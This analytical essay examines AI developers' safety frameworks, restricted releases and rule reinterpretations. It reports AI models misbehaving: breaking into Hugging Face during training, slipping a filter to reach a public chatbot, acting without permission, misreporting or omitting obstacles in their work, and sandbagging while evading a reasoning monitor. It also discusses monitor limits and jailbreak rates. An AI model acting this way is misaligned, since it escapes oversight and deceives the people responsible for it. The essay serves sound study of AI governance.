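Suppose developers regard a 5% rise in overall risk as too small to matter, and measure it from whatever level prevails at the time. One developer relaxes its safeguards and risk rises by 5%. A second compares itself with the new level and adds another 5%. After ten such rounds, risk is

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times what it was at the start, a rise of 63%. After fifteen rounds it has more than doubled. No developer ever approved an increase of more than 5%.

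Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and several others immediately follow to avoid losing business. The slow version is harder to notice because no single decision looks alarming. The arithmetic and the remedy are the same as for the chain of medical implants, each 5% less durable than the last. If every developer measured the increase from the original level, the total increase could never exceed 5%.

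OpenAI's framework measures its High threshold in biology against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, regardless of how much help other AI models have offered since. But under the competitor clause, a rival's release can raise the "baseline risk", and the clause doesn't specify whether OpenAI would measure a "meaningful" increase from the level before or after that release.

The condition that OpenAI stay "more protective" than its rival limits the ratchet. Suppose two developers both have this condition and know each other's safeguards exactly. The one with stronger safeguards can relax them until they are just above the other's. The other developer can't then use the clause, because its safeguards are not the more protective ones, so the decline stops after one round.

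Safeguards can keep falling if a third developer without the condition keeps weakening its own, since each reduction lowers the limit for everyone else. They can also keep falling if developers misjudge each other. Only one of two companies can have the more protective safeguards, but it is easy for each to believe that its own are better.

A single round can also lower safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the rival's stop 90%, OpenAI could go down to 91% and still be more protective. Nine attacks in 100 would then succeed instead of one. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it depends on the same difficult judgements about who would switch to the rival. Requiring a developer to stay more protective than its rival is therefore a useful limit on how far it can lower its safeguards, but a weak one if the rival's are poor.

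### The developers' reply

Anthropic argues that holding back alone may make the world less safe. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Customers would move to less careful companies. The developer that paused would no longer have the most advanced models for its safety research, and governments and competitors would have less reason to listen to it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the rewrite.

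A developer may also prefer a conditional promise it can keep to an unconditional one it expects to break. Some governments avoid strong exchange-rate commitments for the same reason.

The risk of losing customers to a less careful competitor is a stronger reason to stay in the market than to lower safeguards. Suppose two developers each have half the users, and the careful one causes 1 unit of harm per user while the careless one causes 3. The average is 2. If the careful developer withdraws and all its users move to the other, the average rises to 3. If it stays but weakens its safeguards until it causes 2.9, the average is 2.95, barely better than withdrawing. If it keeps its safeguards and loses half its customers to the other developer, the average is still only 2.5. A moderate reduction in safeguards could be defensible if it kept enough users from leaving, but the developer would need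 evidence of how many would leave without it.

This leaves out research and influence, which may matter more than market share. A company that falls a year behind could lose both. These benefits are also the hardest for outsiders to check, and a company can cite them in favour of almost any release. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing at the frontier also causes others to race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies in effect that good practices spread too. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If that is right, strong safeguards help a developer compete for staff, which weakens the case for lowering them.

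Restraint may also harm a developer less than the reply implies. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a pause in releases in November 2026. One day's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise doesn't fit well with the idea that any developer that slows down alone will suffer for it.

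### Calls for shared limits

If careful developers can't hold back alone, the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to every developer. Anthropic's policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. In this case a competitor's conduct raised a standard, which the clauses also allow for in principle but address much less.

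According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic suggested in its October roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development, and it planned a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027.

Amodei followed up on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers do, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He proposes principles as a minimum for effective legislation, then lists what Anthropic is doing voluntarily in the meantime. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, risk assessments that also cover models used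 only inside AI companies, and measures against AI systems that improve their successors without human involvement.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models, postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said the six weeks added before training were a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

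OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman's post, quoted in English by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, began, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, every leading developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that it can monitor what its systems do. OpenAI said it wanted to keep careful companies from being put at a commercial disadvantage, the same problem its competitor clause addresses.

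OpenAI suggested tracking progress toward the thresholds with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. It considered perplexity the closest available thing to an IQ score, but accepted that such scores don't measure whether anyone can control the model. Companies would therefore need a separate way to compare their safeguards, both to set shared limits and to use a competitor clause responsibly.

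A shared minimum would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses, because no developer it covered could lawfully let its safeguards fall below that level. It couldn't recall open models that people have already downloaded, and it would do little about developers in countries that refused to join. Neither proposal had been adopted by the end of November, but both companies had by then held back their own models without waiting for a shared rule, OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November. A leading developer can therefore exercise at least some restraint on its own, although a few weeks or months of it don't show that a company could keep it up while rivals overtook it.

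## Restricted release and evidence borrowed from earlier models

A developer that isn't ready to release a new model without restrictions can offer it only to selected users, or offer it to everyone with some abilities blocked. Both are forms of *restricted release*, an alternative pathway in which the developer argues that the model is safe enough within those limits. In another pathway, the developer reuses old evidence, arguing that a new model can skip some of the tests because it closely resembles one that has already passed.

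OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves room for restricted release because the safeguards a model needs depend partly on how the company plans to distribute it. OpenAI also promises to document why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. For a restricted release, an obvious example is giving more people access.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

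OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

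OpenAI responded by isolating its tests, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening its protections against model theft. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the threshold. Its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes some of the evidence. In one test, experts gave Astra a browser's source code and ordinary research tools but no hints. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws and used them to take control outside the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

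Irregular, an outside security firm, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter category, Critical, although it could have cited these results to argue that Astra fell short of it.

The designation meant Astra needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release. These safeguards had to stop malicious users from getting Astra's help with serious attacks, and stop Astra from attacking anything on its own initiative. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting at the time, did not define a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI set out the two requirements in the same post where it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

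OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and other software checked its answers and could block them. A separate monitor checked Astra's reasoning and actions and could stop a task. Before most OpenAI staff could use a new version, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, and then go through a period of restricted use.

Formally, Astra passed the gate without a waiver. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The system card summarizes the Safeguards Report but omits details that might help attackers.

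### Who got which abilities

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. The limit on who could use Astra was therefore brief, and the restrictions on what each group could do with it mattered more.

| Users | Help with cybersecurity |
|---|---|
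| Ordinary customers | Defensive work, such as checking code for flaws |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk | Less, because Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence |
| A small group of testers | Advanced work from launch |
| Approved users of Daybreak Blue | Advanced defensive work, as access expands after launch |

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the launch version blocked the creation of exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Daybreak Blue is for defenders, who sometimes need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and members must turn on extra account security.

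On OpenAI's test of requests for demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, had completed 90% of the exploit requests with Daybreak Blue. So in this part of the programme, OpenAI gave approved users about as much freedom with the Critical model as with the weaker one, even though each completed request could now involve a more capable attack. This may be reasonable if the vetting is good.

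Anthropic has released one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. The separate names make it easier to tell which safeguards a customer or outside tester had. A finding about what the underlying model can do should apply to both versions, but a test of one version's refusals is little evidence of how the other refuses. With Astra, readers have to check which configuration a result refers to. For example, OpenAI published some of its cyber scores for the Daybreak Blue version and noted that they didn't apply to the ordinary version.

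### When restricted release serves the gate's purpose

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack with a model's help. A general release to 10 million users would include 100 attackers, and safeguards that stopped 99% of them would let one succeed. A restricted release to 10,000 users without those safeguards would include 0.1 attackers on average, so it would do a tenth as much harm even if vetting kept no attackers out.

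This advantage disappears as the group grows. At 100,000 users, the unprotected group would do as much harm as the 10 million protected users, and at a million it would do ten times as much. Vetting that excluded 90% of attackers would reduce the harm from a million-user programme to that of the ordinary release. A restricted release can serve the gate's purpose if the group is small or the vetting is effective, but the developer has to recalculate the risk whenever it admits more people.

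Blocking a model's functions works only as long as the blocks hold. OpenAI tested Astra on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and it refused 91.5% of the cyber ones, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The real risk should be lower, because this test left out the other layers of protection and repeated attempts often fail for the same reason.

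Tests of the whole system were more encouraging. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet their criteria. OpenAI's testers, who could see Astra's private reasoning, found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. But the monitor runs alongside Astra, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some types of connection, it can send a warning but can't pause the model.

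Selecting customers also does little about a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and deliberately let them cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat this way in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a pre-release version of Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

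The tests were different, so both results may be right. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to emphasise that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Astra could still attack someone else's computer while doing a task for an honest, well-vetted customer.

### Harm before release

A release gate can't prevent harm a model does during training or testing. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security.

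On 20 September another OpenAI model, also in training, got around a filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models and stopped letting them use tools. No customer was involved in either incident, so stricter rules about who could buy the models wouldn't have helped.

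The safeguards that OpenAI requires during a Critical model's development cover this danger in principle, but OpenAI has to build and run a model before it can find out that the model is Critical. By the time it reached its August conclusion about Astra, some internal work with the model was already under way without the new controls, and OpenAI paused it. A developer could reduce this gap by applying the stricter controls to any model it expects to approach the threshold.

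Restricted release can make the problem worse if it leads a developer to treat internal use as a safe first stage. Employees may be more trustworthy than the public, but they may also give a model access to source code, computing power and the company's security systems. OpenAI seems to have recognised this with Astra, since it required alignment tests before internal use and kept monitoring the model afterwards.

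### Access widens by steps

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, but this time ChatGPT's paying subscribers had access from the start, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). On a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had first offered to only a few organisations. Sol, which costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken GPT-6 Astra in eleven weeks.

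OpenAI also tightened the ordinary restrictions, and accepted that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. But both new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, after which the company adjusted their refusals. The wider release may still have been safe enough. As with the chains of medical devices, judging that would mean comparing the whole arrangement, including the number of users and the strength of the blocks, with the original one from September.

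### When a new model relies on an old one's tests

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code has a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use it, a developer must first identify a safe reference model for each serious risk. That model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risk unacceptable.

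The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible errors or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

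The developer must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some of the work for that risk, including the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires before release.

The provision makes sense for a slightly smaller or cheaper version of a model that experts have examined thoroughly. It also avoids some of the problems with American medical devices. A model that took the shorter route hasn't completed the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for a later model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. But some models from before the Code, like medical devices from before 1976, may never have had an equally thorough review.

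Benchmark scores are also weaker evidence if a model can hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the company also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But a developer needs another reason to trust a low score before treating the new model as similar to an old one.

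Developers can't reliably judge how similar two models are by their names or sizes. GPT-6.2 Sol is a lighter model than GPT-6 Astra, but it scored much higher on the browser test, so its developer couldn't rely on Astra's cyber evaluations under the Code's conditions.

OpenAI relied less on evidence from earlier models when it released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated them High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but tested the new models' resistance to jailbreaks again. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retesting matters because even a familiar safeguard may not work on a new model. One of OpenAI's detectors uses patterns in a model's internal activity. Those patterns differ between models, so the company has to train the detector separately for each.

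### The release that OpenAI called off

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI shelved the release in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which is useful but can conflict with staying within its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

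OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can refuse to release its own model close to the launch date and under obvious commercial pressure. The news came the day before the company's developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a new model. OpenAI didn't publicly offer GPT-6.1 Astra to a smaller group as a compromise. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

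But this release was probably easier to refuse than some. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI still had a leading product while it delayed an improvement. It was also under scrutiny for the recent incidents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. A release that went wrong might therefore have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. The same gate might not stop the release of a model that OpenAI needed more.

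It's also unclear which gate stopped the release. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, not whether a model reports its work honestly. OpenAI may have taken the failures as evidence that the safeguards required for a Critical model were inadequate, or it may have applied a separate standard for product quality. News reports of the decision give no passing score and no result for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

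GPT-6.2 Astra makes those missing numbers more important. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. According to Infobae, the new system card records that both GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles they met when reporting on their work, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting. It may have since corrected most of the problem and judged the remainder minor, or it may have accepted in November a level of inaccuracy it had refused in September. An outsider would need the standard and both models' scores to know which.

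## Reclassifying the model, reinterpreting the rule, rewriting the rule

Granting a waiver leaves a record that the model failed a test, but deciding that the rule doesn't cover the model, reinterpreting the rule, or rewriting it before release does not. AI developers have done all three since 2025, sometimes for good reasons.

### "Experimental" models and models that aren't "frontier"

In two cases from 2025, developers used reclassification to postpone or skip the public safety report. They may still have done the testing.

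Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, a product director at Google, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to get feedback before the full launch. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within a week, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and about two months before general availability.

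The "experimental" label would have made sense for a trial with a few hundred users. Once the public has access, the risk is the same whether Google calls the model experimental or finished.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card, its name for the same kind of report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The next day, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers "every frontier model" OpenAI plans to release, with o1 and o3 as examples, but doesn't define "frontier". It also covers minor updates whose abilities have grown unexpectedly.

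OpenAI had a better case than Google. GPT-4.1 was weaker at reasoning than the company's best models, so it was unlikely to reach a threshold that they hadn't. However, only testing can show whether a model's abilities have grown unexpectedly, and outsiders would look for the results in a system card.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week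 after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro.

That inference is plausible but unproven, and some of the gain may come from the extra time Deep Think spends on each answer. But Google's promise depends on performance, not on which model the mode uses, so a mode that scores more than twice as high seems to qualify either way. If Google ran further tests, it may have met the promise, but Gallagher reports no published results that would confirm it.

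xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's reason was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rule, and argues that a coding model may be more dangerous if it lies, because it often acts on its own. Unless the framework had an exception for coding models, this was an open breach that xAI described as a reclassification.

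A strict rule can create pressure to reclassify. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a developer that faces a costly pause if its model crosses a threshold, and no consequences if it doesn't, has a strong reason to doubt any evidence that the model has crossed it. Federal agencies could similarly avoid the waiver procedure by relabelling their systems.

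### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

The best-documented case of reinterpretation involves GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

A table in the Preparedness Framework describes the risk at each capability threshold and lists the safeguards that OpenAI must have. For High cyber capability, the list includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are safeguards against a model that acts harmfully on its own initiative, such as by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control.

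The Midas Project, a watchdog group that publishes Gallagher's work, complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. It argued that this broke California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

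OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published when it released the model. The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

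The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, which explains that a model with both long-range autonomy and High cyber capability could get past OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. Its only condition is that the internal deployment be large-scale.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Each row pairs a risk with safeguards against it, and the risk of a model escaping control appears only in the sentence about autonomy. A reader could reasonably assume that the safeguard isn't necessary if the risk can't arise.

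Another passage supports the Midas Project's position. A separate table lists abilities that OpenAI is still studying. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI writes that it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. This isn't decisive, because the column is headed "Potential response" and OpenAI may have written the row only for autonomous models.

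The stronger evidence is in an appendix on how to show that misalignment safeguards are good enough. One accepted argument is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which must be supported by tests of long-range autonomy. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, this argument would have almost no use, since any model that could rely on it would already be exempt. The better reading is therefore that a High cyber model needs misalignment safeguards, and that lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement.

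The two readings place different burdens of proof on OpenAI. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to demonstrate in a Safeguards Report that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act autonomously, or else show that other safeguards were adequate. OpenAI read the rule as letting it skip that report as long as it didn't believe the model was autonomous.

OpenAI would have had trouble proving that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests of this ability and relied on substitute tests. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), agreed.

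The system card's evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that it was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it failed the simulations with the toughest defences and solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. It may well have lacked the autonomy that OpenAI's definition describes. However, Apollo Research, which tested its capacity for sabotage, noted that the model's growing abilities may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do.

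OpenAI also treated uncertainty cautiously in only one half of its argument. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it assumed the model was not autonomous because it had no proof of autonomy.

OpenAI also could not easily have relied on its other safeguards. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it saw the monitoring data as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

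Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted the lapse nor updated its plan before the release. The criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading is right, because the company noticed the problem before launch and could have changed the text and published its reasons.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of harm that misalignment safeguards are supposed to prevent. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because it involved a different model. But it is a good reason not to let developers skip a safeguard based on a belief that a model lacks an ability they can't properly measure.

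In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework.

### Anthropic's security standard, eight days before a launch

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under the amended standard on 22 May.

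The standard is part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The earlier text excluded attacks by employees working for a hostile state. The amendment also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that it weakened the standard at the last minute so that Anthropic could meet it. He also pointed out that the public didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. The change was small if only a handful of engineers had it, but if most of the research staff did, the standard no longer covered a large share of the people best placed to steal the model.

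There is a reasonable argument for the new wording, because an employee who needs the weights to do their job is much harder to stop than an outside hacker, and whoever wrote the original standard may not have realised how hard. But Anthropic must have had a good idea of the state of its own security when it made the change. It had no urgent need to change the standard that week if it already met it, and if it didn't, the amendment had the same effect as a waiver.

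A waiver might have been better than the amendment. Anthropic could have recorded that Opus 4 would launch without full protection against insiders, explained why, and set a date for fixing the gap. The old standard would then have remained as a target, whereas the amendment lowered it for every later ASL-3 model too.

### What OpenAI did when a model might be Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a safeguards standard for that level. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it paused only the work that did not yet meet its new security controls.

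OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, while some training and evaluation continued because they met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI could argue that it began only with the designation on 1 September, by which time the new controls existed. But in February, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If the duty began on 7 August, development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a standard.

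The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish that standard, so OpenAI could also argue that its new internal controls counted as one. On 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" the controls over the preceding weeks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any work on Astra continued before a standard existed. OpenAI seems to have treated "halt further development" as "halt development that doesn't meet the new controls", which is a sensible policy but looser than the framework's text.

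The controls were substantive. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. A complete halt might also have delayed the safety work, since researchers need to run a model to test safeguards on it.

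OpenAI promised in the same post to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023, although the 2025 version had changed a good deal, including the risk categories. OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in the rewrite. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

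On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. These include structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for good results.) By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced such reviews and was training its frontier models without live internet access, but the new version of the framework hadn't appeared.

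OpenAI's practice is therefore stricter than its published rules in several ways. This is better than the reverse, but the company can relax an unwritten practice without telling anyone.

### Learning or escape?

Developers have good reason to amend their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before they had models with the dangerous abilities, and some of their guesses were bad. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls itself a "living document" for this reason. Under that version, OpenAI tested safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards on. A low score might mean only that the model refused those particular questions. Version 2 calls this approach "flawed" and replaces it with separate tests of each safeguard.

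A developer can use the same argument to get rid of any rule that has become inconvenient. Three questions help to tell learning from escape when a change loosens a rule:

- Did the developer make the change before it knew how the model would do under the old rule?
- Did it explain the change publicly?
- Would it have made the change if the model had passed?

| Change | Before the result was known? | Explained? | Likely if the model had passed? |
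|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion from its tracked risks, April 2025 | Partly, since it had rated some models "medium" but none "high" | Yes | Perhaps |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Probably not | Briefly | Not that week |
| OpenAI clarifies when misalignment safeguards apply, February 2026 | No | Yes | Probably not |

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it didn't meet the framework's new criteria for severe harm and because society-wide measures would deal with it better. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that other company policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning, would continue to cover it. This reasoning applies equally to models that would have passed, which counts in its favour. But under the framework's first version, a "high" rating for persuasion would have blocked a release, so the change also removed a potential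 obstacle.

The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of escape than it looks, because revision dates aren't random. If they were, a developer that revised its policy twice a year would have only about a 4% chance of doing so in the eight days before a particular launch. But people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it for the first time, so even an honest developer will find many of its mistakes just before a launch. OpenAI may well have noticed the ambiguity about autonomy only when a model first reached High in cybersecurity.

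The most important question is whether the developer would have changed the rule without a launch pending. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A developer can make the answer clearer by applying the new wording only to later models. If the old rule is mistaken and the current model needs relief, the developer can grant that model a waiver and record it. A developer that insists on using the new rule immediately may still be right, but it has given up the easiest way to show that the launch didn't motivate the change.

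These questions don't apply in the same way to a change that tightens a rule. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident because it had learned from a bad result.

### What California requires when a framework changes

SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework without anyone's approval. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for how convincing the justification must be.

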